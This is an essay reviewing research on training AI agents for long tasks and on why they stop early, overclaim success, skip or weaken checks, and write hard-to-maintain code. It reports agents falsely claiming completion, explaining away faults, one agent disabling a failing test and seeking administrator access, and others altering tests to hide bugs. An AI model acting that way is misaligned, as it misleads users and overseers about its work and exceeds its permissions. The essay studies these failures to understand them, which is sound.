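Long training tasks are expensive to collect, so Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built them from short ones in *h1*. They chained grade-school maths problems together by using the answer to each in the next. In their example, the answer to the first problem is the amount a babysitter earned. The second problem sets the price of a wallet at ten times that amount, and its answer is how much more money a girl needs to buy the wallet. That number becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third problem. The model receives the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if its final answer is right.

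Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in stages, with 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared it with models trained with the same amount of computation on single problems, on chains of five, or on a random mix of all five lengths. The table gives the percentage of test chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
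|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Stages up to two | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Stages up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Extra training on single problems improved the model's results on single problems but hardly changed its results on chains. Training only on chains of five made it worse at them, probably because it initially solved fewer than 4 per cent and so rarely earned a reward. Staged training nearly tripled its success rate on chains of five, though it still failed nine times in ten.

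Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need skills that single problems don't teach. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8 per cent of single problems should solve 69 per cent of pairs, but this one solved 35 per cent. They write the chance of still being right after problem j as

s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1}

where p is accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at that point in the chain, for example in carrying forward the right intermediate value. If every σ_j were 1, this would reduce to p^H.

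Harder arithmetic may also contribute to the shortfall, because inserting one answer into the next problem can produce larger or more awkward numbers than the original problem had. Giving the model the same numbers in separate problems would show how much of the shortfall comes from chaining.

The model in the fifth row of the table could have improved on long chains without learning anything specific to their later stages. Training in stages on chains of up to two problems multiplied its success on pairs by 1.6 and its success on chains of five by 1.75. Every chain of five begins with a chain of two, so getting better at pairs also helps with chains of five. If the model had improved only at single problems and at getting through the first two in a chain, the formula would predict that success on chains of five would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

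Motwani and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of this model mathematically. The useful signal in a batch of N attempts grows with N·s_H, the expected number of successes. Before training, s_H falls exponentially with chain length, so the number of attempts needed to train directly at full length grows exponentially too. Staged training moves to the next length only once the current one is reliable, so most attempts reach the new step, and the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to length.

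The proof assumes that training at a shorter length can't improve the extra skill needed at a longer one. It explains why training in stages helps, but because of that assumption, it isn't evidence about whether that skill carries over.

Staged training also helped with problems that had not been built as chains. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the model's score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary training on single problems. On propositional logic, its score rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4 per cent. Its score on geometry fell slightly. *R-Horizon* (2025), which also trains models on chained problems, reports that they then divide a limited reasoning budget more sensibly.

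### More turns and more hours

The h1 models wrote their answers without using tools. *AgentGym-RL* trained agents that interacted with an environment, and varied how many turns they could take. On a search task, agents with a limit of ten turns could explore further, but their training often collapsed and they repeated themselves needlessly. With a limit of five, training was stable but the reward levelled off. The paper's method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it at intervals. It ended training with a higher reward than either fixed limit.

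This comparison covers training rewards on one of the five kinds of task. Some questions can't be answered in five turns, which may also partly explain the five-turn agent's ceiling. On the search task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the staged method answered 38 per cent of test questions, against 19 per cent for the original Qwen2.5 model. But that gain includes the whole effect of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the staging contributed.

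Researchers could measure carry-over by giving an agent trained with five turns ten turns instead and checking whether it uses them well. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on web-browsing agents and found that those trained with a five-step limit often stopped too soon. An agent trained on short episodes may therefore learn to take the right individual steps but also learn to stop too early.

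KLong tested much longer episodes. Liu and colleagues first trained their 106-billion-parameter model to imitate runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many runs were too long for the model's context window, so they cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the research paper at the start of each. After this training, the agent averaged 733 turns per task, up from 115, and worked for 8.9 hours, up from 1.5. Its score on PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. The model learned to sustain long tasks by training on pieces of long runs, though those runs came from an agent that could already sustain such tasks.

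Liu and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit in stages. The score was 57.3 after training with a two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. They credit the longer limits for the gains, but each stage also gave the model more training. They compare each stage with the one before, but a fairer comparison would be with a model trained for just as long with the limit fixed at two hours. The scores are averages over 20 papers, so gains of a point or two could easily be chance.

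Reinforcement learning improved KLong only a little on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Compared with the version trained only to imitate Claude, it solved 314 rather than 304 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 8 rather than 7 of 48 hard terminal tasks, and 23 rather than 15 of 300 tasks on a security benchmark. If the longer limits had taught a general habit of working carefully over a long period, one might expect larger gains on other long tasks, although a lack of specific skills could hide the habit's effect.

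Training under time limits didn't make the agent quit early. It took more turns per task as reinforcement learning went on, even though every limit was shorter than a full task can take. But unfinished attempts still earned credit and, early on, the agent couldn't end the task, so the result may not hold where unfinished attempts score zero.

### What success rates leave out

These results count against the strongest version of the short-episode view, that an agent can't do long work unless it has trained at that length. Models solved longer Sudoku puzzles than they had practised, and KLong worked for nearly nine hours after imitating shorter pieces of work. If a commercial agent fails on long jobs, the length of its training episodes isn't enough to explain the failure.

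Training length still matters, because training on single problems did little to improve performance on chains, and raising the length limit in stages worked better than either fixed limit in ScalingInter-RL. But the ability explanation accounts for these gains as well as the short-episode explanation does. In h1, longer tasks seem to have taught the model the skill of carrying results forward. The model had no chance to save effort early in a way that harmed later work, so the experiment couldn't show whether longer episodes would make a model less willing to do that.

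Most of the models were small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), and most of the tasks had a single right answer or a fixed goal. A Sudoku agent submits only a grid. It writes no report that could exaggerate what it did and no code that someone else has to maintain. KLong's research tasks are closer to real work, but its grader scores the reproduced code against a rubric. That score doesn't measure whether the agent described its work honestly, so an agent's success rate could double even if it still claimed success every time it failed.

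Dang and colleagues found that, on one terminal task, an agent trained on openings of medium length succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took an average of 13 turns. An agent trained on openings twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and took an average of 23. These numbers are very small, but the records of failed attempts on another task show how the agent with the longer training went wrong. It often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, then broke the script while trying to fix it. In other attempts it checked only the most obvious features of its work and stopped with faults still in the program.

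## Why agents stop early and report success

On much larger jobs, agents also stop while the program still has faults, usually with plenty of time left. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 linked steps. In one project, the agent must write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then update it one version per step, up to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours per step and can read a timer. After each step, a grader runs tests, mostly hidden from the agent, that cover the new behaviour and usually the old behaviour too.

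A step passes only if it passes every check, and a project is solved only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 57 per cent of its steps but solving the whole project in 18.5 per cent of attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 projects were not solved by any model. Agents passed 70 per cent of the steps that followed a pass but 14 per cent of those that followed a failure. Faults carried over from earlier steps could explain this gap, but so could differences in difficulty between projects. Running each step from a correct starting point would separate the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that to future work.

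### Time left unused

Only 12 per cent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24 and 37 per cent of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Two models ran out of time more often: Qwen 3.8 Max in 39 per cent of its failed steps and MiMo 2.6 Pro in 24 per cent.

A shortage of time therefore can't explain most of the failures. Failing agents also didn't stop sooner than successful ones. When the same model passed a step in one attempt and failed it in another, the two sessions were about equally long (median ratio 1.05). Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents work until they judge the job complete, and are often wrong.

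A learned habit of stopping after a certain amount of work would give the same ratio, because it would end good and bad sessions alike. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first, close to the time limit in several open training recipes. That could be a coincidence. If a learned limit were responsible, sessions on large steps would end at about the same point as sessions on small ones.

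### What the final reports claimed

Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort a sample of 2,157 final reports without telling it which model had written each report or whether the step had passed.

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Claims completion and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
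| No final report | 19% |

On passed steps, agents claimed completion without naming a shortcoming 73 per cent of the time. Since 65 per cent of all steps failed, the chance that a step had failed despite such a claim was

(0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.57

A user who knew nothing else about a step would expect it to have failed with a probability of 65 per cent, and an unqualified claim of completion would lower that only to 57 per cent. The claims were more informative from some models than from others:

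| Model | Steps failed | Steps failed despite an unqualified claim | Failed steps where the agent reported a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | at most 37% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% |

Opus 5.5 sorted some of its own reports without being told which were its own. A second round of sorting gave the same label 94.5 per cent of the time, which is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy.

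Many of the wrong claims may have been sincere. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make existing code faster, and these fail unless the new code is faster than a reference solution. In 88 per cent of such failures, the code gave correct output but was too slow. An agent that truthfully reported that its code was correct and faster than before would still count as having claimed completion on a failed step. On other steps, agents often stopped because their own tests passed, but those tests could contain the same misreading of the specification as the code. The ability view explains such mistakes without assuming that agents tend to exaggerate.

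This explanation works less well when the agent saw the fault. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation called for 0. It accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. It may have misjudged whether to trust the documentation or the older code, or training may have rewarded it for accepting a convenient excuse.

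In 26 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported a gap in its work but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Some agents may already have tried everything they could think of, in which case stopping with a list of faults would be reasonable. Others may have learned that an incomplete job with a good explanation scores well enough.

Greenblatt almost never saw Opus 4.5 or 4.6 volunteer doubts, whereas Opus 5.5 reported gaps in about two-thirds of its failed steps. The newer model may be more candid. But these steps also came with detailed specifications and often with tests it could run, so it had clearer evidence of what was missing than the older models had on Greenblatt's loosely specified jobs.

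### False claims on other kinds of work

How often a model makes false claims also varies with the type of task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot by writing code and end each attempt by calling a function that takes a report and a verdict on whether they succeeded. An agent using Astra failed 20 of 75 attempts and claimed success on 3 of those failures. Two agents using Claude Opus models claimed success on 13 of 38 failures and 11 of 41, respectively.

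In the robot tests, many failed Opus attempts ended without a verdict, sometimes because the budget ran out. Among the failures where the agent did give a verdict, about half of the Opus verdicts were false, compared with 3 of 17 for Astra. On the software projects, however, Opus 5.5 admitted gaps far more often than GPT-6 Astra. The numbers in the robot tests are small and the Opus versions may differ, but the rate of false claims on one kind of work may not predict the rate on another well.

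Agents can also falsely report success on short, easy tasks. On AppWorld, the simulated set of consumer apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed it in 76 per cent of their failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Some of these agents may have had no other natural way to end a task, in which case almost any failure they didn't notice would lead to a false claim.

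*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents acting in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, 65 to 88 per cent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, such as moving closer to its target, so overlooking one last detail can't explain those reports.

OpenAI's older o3 model similarly made false claims about its own actions. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the company attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The paper measures how often agents oversell incomplete work, but doesn't test what causes it.

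The paper also suggests that short, easy training tasks may be partly to blame for false reports of success, even if the grader would catch any false claim. If the model always does the work it reports on these tasks, the reward never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it. The model could then learn to end every task with a confident report, which would be false only when it met a job it couldn't finish.

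On this account, false claims should be rare on easy tasks and common on hard ones. The higher rate on easier AppWorld tasks is evidence against it, though a task that is easy by a benchmark's standards may still be unlike anything in a model's training.

### Complaints from developers

Benchmarks don't include a user who has to act on a false report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation didn't support. In 22.6 per cent of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent inaccurately reported its own work. That is about 3,600 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions, although one session can contain several.

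In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of "task 211" and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said it had reviewed the documentation and code, run checks, and found all ten items complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because the database had no extra_ips column. The agent would probably have found the fault if it had tried the feature once in the developer's set-up.

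The true rate could be higher, because the study counts only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation. It omits those that developers fixed without comment or never found. The developers in the sample also chose to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

Problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message over time, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and apparent completion more effectively than honest reporting because honesty is harder to measure, which would fit the weak-grading view. However, the rise in share wasn't statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate reports were more common in command-line sessions, which became a larger part of the sample, so this shift could account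 for some of the overall rise.

The logs show little about why individual reports were wrong. Of the causes assigned to inaccurate reports, 48 per cent were labelled "cannot determine". A transcript can show that the agent said a feature worked and the developer then got an error, but not whether the agent could have recognised the fault.

### Stopping with no limit to avoid

Without a turn limit, agents have one less immediate reason to hurry. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) set no such limit when it asked agents to build a complete Python library from a single written specification. Even the best set-up passed only about 40 per cent of the original libraries' tests on average. The researchers classed a run as terminated early if the agent declared itself finished in under 100 turns.

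Qwen3-Thinking stopped early and reported success on 49 per cent of the 104 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Both ran in the same scaffold with no turn limit, so the difference more likely comes from the models, through either their training or their ability. Ability could matter because an agent that can see what work remains has more reason to continue, and Sonnet 4 also wrote much better libraries.

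The researchers propose that Qwen3-Thinking didn't run its code because it had already concluded, by reasoning, that the code was correct. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their cut-off is also crude, since an agent could finish a small library in 80 turns or leave a large one incomplete after 200.

GPT-5 terminated early on only 13 per cent of tasks, but on another 84.5 per cent it never declared that it had finished. It tended to stop and wait for a user to confirm that it should continue, and nobody replied. Waiting for approval can be sensible when a user is present, and an agent that waits isn't claiming success. These results come from late-2025 models, but they show that an agent can make few premature claims of success and still not finish its work.

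### Goals an agent can count

An agent building a library has to judge when the library is complete. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduced that difficulty by asking for a fixed number of items. Agents had to search three open-source projects for files and other items that met a condition, and submit them until a checker had accepted a set number of different ones, such as 50. The individual items were deliberately easy.

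Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 each reached a target of 50 items on seven of nine tasks, but reached a target of 100 on only three. Telling the agents to keep a checklist of accepted items and the number remaining didn't increase the number of successes. If the risk of failure were the same for each item, doubling the target would square the success rate, giving five or six successes. Three is lower, but with nine tasks the difference could be chance.

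In a more controlled test, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on 36 tasks with targets of 10 to 100 items. They used the agent framework LangGraph and varied the support around the model:

| Set-up | Reached the target | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| With a record of its earlier actions | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| With software that tracks progress and blocks early exits | 78% | 0% | 22% |

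Blocking early exits without tracking progress raised the success rate only from 17 to 22 per cent. The agents kept working, but nearly three-quarters of their submissions were duplicates. This suggests that stopping early was not the main problem.

These results favour the context view. The same model went from 17 to 72 per cent when it received a record of what it had done, so it already had most of the ability the task required. The 78 per cent figure is less informative about persistence, because the tracking software also removed duplicates and moved the agent on to search results it hadn't seen. The record alone helped older models less. GPT-4.1 rose from 31 to 47 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini didn't improve.

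The outcomes in each row of the table add up to 100 per cent, so none of these GPT-5.4 runs ended in a false claim of completion. Agents that stopped early either asked the user something or ended without claiming to have reached the target. An external count may make it harder for an agent to believe, or pretend, that it has finished.

### Carrying on when the task is impossible

Other agents don't stop when they should. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) tested agents on 102 bug-fixing tasks after breaking the environment in twelve ways. Six of the faults, such as read-only source code, made the task impossible without outside help. Agents had 80 steps and could end a run honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified.

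For each kind of fault, the researchers listed the observations that would establish it. With read-only code, for example, the agent had to see that it couldn't edit the file, then either check who owned it or try and fail to change its permissions. Across 19,371 runs of eight models, agents facing one of the six impossible situations nearly always collected enough evidence to establish the fault, on average by the eighth step. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34 per cent of runs used up the whole budget.

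Some agents kept trying to get past the obstacle. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly retried the edit, tried to gain administrator access, and disabled the failing test. In the impossible situations, every request for help that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Agents stopped before that point in only 1.3 per cent of runs.

When agents were then given a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, while agents took just as long to collect the evidence. Many could therefore recognise the impasse well enough to stop when the scaffold gave them an approved way to do so. However, in ten runs with temporary faults that another retry would have cleared, agents asked for help too soon and submitted no fix.

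The scaffold isn't the whole explanation, because the models behaved very differently from one another without the tool. Neither version of GPT-5.6 ever used up its budget, while Kimi K2.5 did so in over 85 per cent of the impossible runs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame training that rewards completion, but they didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

The results also bear on 1a3orn's argument that agents learn to admit failure early in a run but never late in one. These agents had the evidence by about the eighth step, so agents can persist too long even without a fault that appears only after hours of work. A lack of long impossible tasks in training could still make the problem worse on longer jobs.

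### Both failures in one model

No model was tested on both the linked software projects and the impossible bug fixes, so comparing the two can't show that the same agent stops too early on one task and persists too long on another. The counting experiments come closer to showing this, because GPT-5.4 in the standard LangGraph set-up stopped early on some search tasks and ran out of steps on others.

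The framework could change how the agent failed. On a second set of tasks, which required small edits and checks, GPT-5.4 completed none in either of two standard frameworks. It ran out of steps every time in LangGraph, while in the other framework it stopped early 46 per cent of the time and ran out of steps in the rest. A fixed preference for finishing quickly can't explain that difference, since the model and the tasks were the same.

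Agents might be responding to visible feedback, stopping when tests pass and continuing while something fails. Training that rewards passing tests could produce both behaviours. This explanation would fit the agents that stopped on the software projects once their own tests passed, and those that kept trying to edit a read-only file. But it doesn't fit the failed steps where agents named a failing check themselves and stopped with an hour left.

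## Why agents skip or weaken their checks

An agent that stops once its own tests pass relies on those tests to reveal any faults. An agent that leaves a fault in its work may have run no check, run one too narrow to reveal the fault, or run a good check and misread the result. Forcing agents to run tests before they finish would help only in the first case.

### Tests that miss the fault

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) recorded what agents did before submitting their work. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the result and doesn't know that it is working on a chain. Ten agents tried each chain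 eight times.

In the first attempts, agents ran tests before 97 per cent of about 55,500 submissions, so missing checks explain few of the failures. Overall, 8.6 per cent of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3 per cent of those that followed a passing test run. Since 59 per cent of the failures came after a passing run, submissions without one must have failed about 9 per cent of the time. Hearing that the agent's tests had passed would therefore give a user almost no extra reason to trust the work.

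Testing may still have helped earlier. An agent that sees a test fail, fixes the code and tests again ends with a passing run, and these figures don't measure how bad its submission would have been without the tests. Agents may also test more on harder requests.

In one chain, based on a library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that give a function extra behaviour. Two of them also had to work alone, and they did. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 rewrote the decorators on the grounds that they were only one commit old and had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It tested the combined form and reported that all 41 application tests passed. But the two decorators no longer worked alone, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain. Five of the other nine agents got this request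 right on their first attempt.

GPT-5.6 had tested the new behaviour but not what the change might break. Forty-four per cent of the first failures in a chain involved damage to behaviour that already worked.

Agents could skip checks more often late in a long session. In LongDS-Bench, agents took fewer steps per request towards the end. BOBA-Bench can't test this because every request starts a new conversation.

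### How a mistake damages later requests

On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time but only 51 per cent of chains. A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after the last request. Most of the drop is ordinary compounding. By the p^H formula, an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time gets through 20 requests without an error in

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

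or 36 per cent of chains. The agents actually got through 39 per cent without an error, and in others they repaired the damage before the end.

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether mistakes also make later requests harder. They took requests that followed an undetected mistake and had the same model attempt them starting from the developers' correct code. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the original mistake didn't count again.

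| Model | Failed from the developers' code | Failed from its own code after an undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. When an agent's code had passed the hidden tests, it was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code, with an average difference of about 1 percentage point. The damage therefore comes mostly from the mistakes, not from the agent having written the code. Agents seldom fix the mistakes later. Only 27 per cent of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

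### One message from outside

In another run, when the agent failed any request but the last in a chain, it was told only that outside verification had failed, and it had one round to repair its work before the next request. This raised chain completion from 51 to 59 per cent on average, with gains ranging from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working feature broke.

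The extra round gave agents more time as well as a warning, so the warning may not explain the whole gain. But the message's content clearly mattered. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17 per cent of its mistakes in one round after the bare message, and 45 per cent when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message for four rounds raised the repair rate only to 29 per cent.

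Context limits can't easily explain these results, because every request began with an empty context window. Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models in three other scaffolds on a smaller set of chains, and none of the scaffolds increased the number of chains completed.

### Whether agents can find mistakes by reviewing

If agents can repair some mistakes once they know about them, they might need only a careful review to find them. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired them with correct implementations of the same requests by the same model. Each model then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers started afresh and could write and run tests.

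The reviewing agents were right 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter, but rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, judged both implementations correctly in only 19 per cent of pairs. Telling these agents to be more suspicious would mostly replace false approvals with false rejections.

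The GPT models also accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 per cent of other models'. A model that misunderstood a specification while coding may misunderstand it the same way when reviewing the code.

This is close to the test proposed earlier for the ability view, in which an agent is asked in a fresh session which finished patches are broken. The agent usually can't tell. The result also matters for developers who use models as graders. Opus 5.5 rejected 23 per cent of wrong work and 8 per cent of correct work. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer with those rates would have to deduct more than 6 units to outweigh 1 unit of saved effort.

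The reviewers faced unusually hard mistakes, since an agent had already submitted each one as finished. Some may not have been mistakes. When a second model re-examined the disputed failures in BOBA-Bench, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. An agent couldn't have caught those by checking its work against the specification.

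### Two counts of the same failures

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust, with time limits of two to ten hours. No combination of model and scaffold solved more than 30 per cent. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to review the records of 526 failed attempts from ten of the projects. It found some gap in the agent's local checking in 524 of them, but poor self-verification was the primary cause of failure in only 21.

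The 524 are failures in which better local tests could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission. That is true of almost any attempt that fails a hidden test, whatever went wrong. The figure would be stronger evidence that checking matters if gaps in local testing were rarer in successful attempts, but the analysis covered only failures. Cuadron and Gupta compared failed and accepted submissions in a sample of 600, and found that the agent's last test run had passed in 78 per cent of the failed ones and 73 per cent of the accepted ones.

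In 21 attempts, a bad check was the main reason for the failure. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. It wrote its own test loop, got 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted its work. The official tests were stricter and included invalid cases that its loop had silently accepted. In other attempts, the agent changed a test in a way that hid the bug.

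Each failure was assigned only one primary cause, so the count of 21 leaves out attempts where weak checking contributed to a failure with a different primary cause. An agent that chose the wrong algorithm and then tested it badly could be counted among the 219 implementation failures. In another 165 attempts, the agent ran out of time. One of these agents was still working on a Java code-analysis server at the time limit, with most functions failing, and better tests would have done little to help.

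These figures support the claims that better checks could have revealed nearly all the faults (524) and that bad checking was seldom the main problem (21). They don't show how many failed attempts would have succeeded with better checks, since an agent also has to fix the faults it finds. One model produced all the labels, and Desai and colleagues didn't measure whether another model would agree.

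### Misread results

Agents sometimes submit work even after their own checks find a fault. In at least 43 of 300 failed submissions sampled from BOBA-Bench, the agent's output named a test that later failed in hidden grading, and the last mention of that test in the output showed it still failing. Agents can explain such results away, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did in the linked projects of Zeng and colleagues.

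An agent can also go wrong by relying on an outdated test. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Fable 5 found two old tests failing because an earlier request had deliberately changed the output format. It mistook the failures for a bug and restored the old format, which undid part of the work from two earlier requests. It then reported that all 87 tests passed. The benchmark contributed to the error by hiding the updated tests that a real project would normally contain.

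In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) studied misreading by giving smaller models records of test runs and asking what the records established. In one condition, the model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses, but only 32 of those also gave the right verdict. In the other eight, it declined to give a verdict that the facts supported. Training that rewards confident claims wouldn't explain this excessive caution.

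A second experiment produced the opposite pattern. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence supported. A developer who graded only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

Gao also traced a repair that passed its tests for the wrong reason. The task, from the web framework Django, was to make an explicit flush command send waiting output immediately. A Qwen model instead made every write flush automatically and left the command doing nothing. The project's test writes text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. It also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no flush function, which had worked before.

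The Qwen model correctly identified the test result as a pass but wrongly concluded that the command worked. A training grader that relied on the same test would have rewarded this patch as much as a correct one. Gao's cases come from a few tasks and don't show how often such errors happen.

### What a check earns in training

Training could discourage checking even if the hidden grader is perfect. The grader examines the work anyway, so the agent's own check raises its reward only if it leads to a better submission. Suppose the work is faulty with probability m, the check exposes the fault with probability s, and the agent then fixes it with probability r. If a pass earns 1 and the check adds c to a length penalty, the check is worth

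m·s·r − c

With m = 0.05, s = 0.3 and r = 0.4, the first term is 0.006, so a penalty of 0.01 would outweigh it.

The check also helps the user when the agent can't fix a fault. In this example, the agent fails to fix 60 per cent of the faults it finds, but it can still report them, which may save someone from building on broken code. If the reward depends only on the final code, the agent earns nothing in training for reporting them.

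Trained agents still run tests in practice. They did so before nearly every BOBA-Bench submission, and the agents in *SWE-Master* worked for more turns after reinforcement learning than before. Tests can be worth the added length because they help an agent reach a working patch, and some training recipes have no length penalty. But training may fail to teach agents how to design a test that would show the finished work to be wrong. The BOBA-Bench results are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with agents simply lacking the ability.

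Extra checks at the end seem to change little. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that when agents repeatedly verified their own fixes on SWE-bench Verified, 78 to 85 per cent of the passes over the code led to no change. In training, those passes would have used tokens without earning any reward. The comparison suggested earlier of models that differ only in the length penalty could also measure how much each one checks.

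Longer episodes would make a check worth more. For GPT-6 Astra, an undetected mistake made the next request 15 percentage points more likely to fail. If that effect lasted for ten more requests, each worth 1, catching the mistake would save an average of 1.5 later successes as well as the current one. The check's expected benefit would rise from 0.006 to 0.015, more than the 0.01 penalty. The study measured the effect only on the next request, so the ten-request duration is an assumption.

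### Rewarding better tests

Developers can also reward the quality of the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) divides bug fixing between two agents so that a single misunderstanding doesn't shape both the patch and its test. One agent writes the tests, the software locks them, and the other agent revises the code until the tests pass. Reinforcement learning rewards the test writer for valid tests that distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

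| Set-up | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Untrained repair agent, no added tests | 61.2% |
| Same repair agent, tests from the untrained test writer | 57.3% |
| Same repair agent, tests from GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Both agents trained | 72.6% |

Poor tests were worse than none, so making an agent check more without improving its tests could lower its success rate. The repair agent did better with GPT-5.6's tests, which shows that it could use good feedback. The gain in the last row comes only partly from better tests, because the repair agent was also trained.

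A test can also become more informative without training. One method in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* runs the same bug-reproducing test with and without the patch. If the result is the same, the test can't show that the patch fixed anything. A search that used this comparison solved 52.8 per cent of issues in about half as many steps as a control that made eight attempts, which solved 46.8 per cent.

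Both sets of results come from single bug fixes, so they don't show whether an agent trained this way would still write tests that distinguish correct code from incorrect code after several hours, or without software that locks the tests in place. BOBA-Bench would be suitable for testing this. If the habit lasted, the failure rate late in a chain would be much lower with a passing test run than without one. Cuadron and Gupta found little difference, at 8.3 against 8.6 per cent.

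## Why agent-written code gets harder to change

Hidden tests show whether an agent's code still works after the last request in a chain, but not how much work the next request will take. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many passing patches for poor quality, but the study covered only single patches. In a longer project, every edit can look sensible on its own while the program gets harder to change.

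### Three small edits

Suppose an agent writes a program to total the sales from a chain of stores. The program reads sales files in CSV, a plain-text table format. One function loops over the rows and adds up the amounts, and another prints the total.

The first request is to accept JSON files. The agent copies the loop, adapts the copy to JSON, and adds an "if" to choose between the two. The second request concerns one store that records refunds as positive numbers, so the agent adds a special case to the CSV loop. The third is to print totals by month, with an option to leave out refunds. The agent has to make this change in both loops and fit it around the special case. One function now handles two file formats, one store's way of recording refunds, monthly totals, and the option to leave out refunds.

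At the first request, the agent could instead have written two short functions, one for each format, that produce the same kind of record, and kept a single loop to add up the records. The monthly totals would then have needed one change instead of two. That design takes more work at first and saves work only at the third request.

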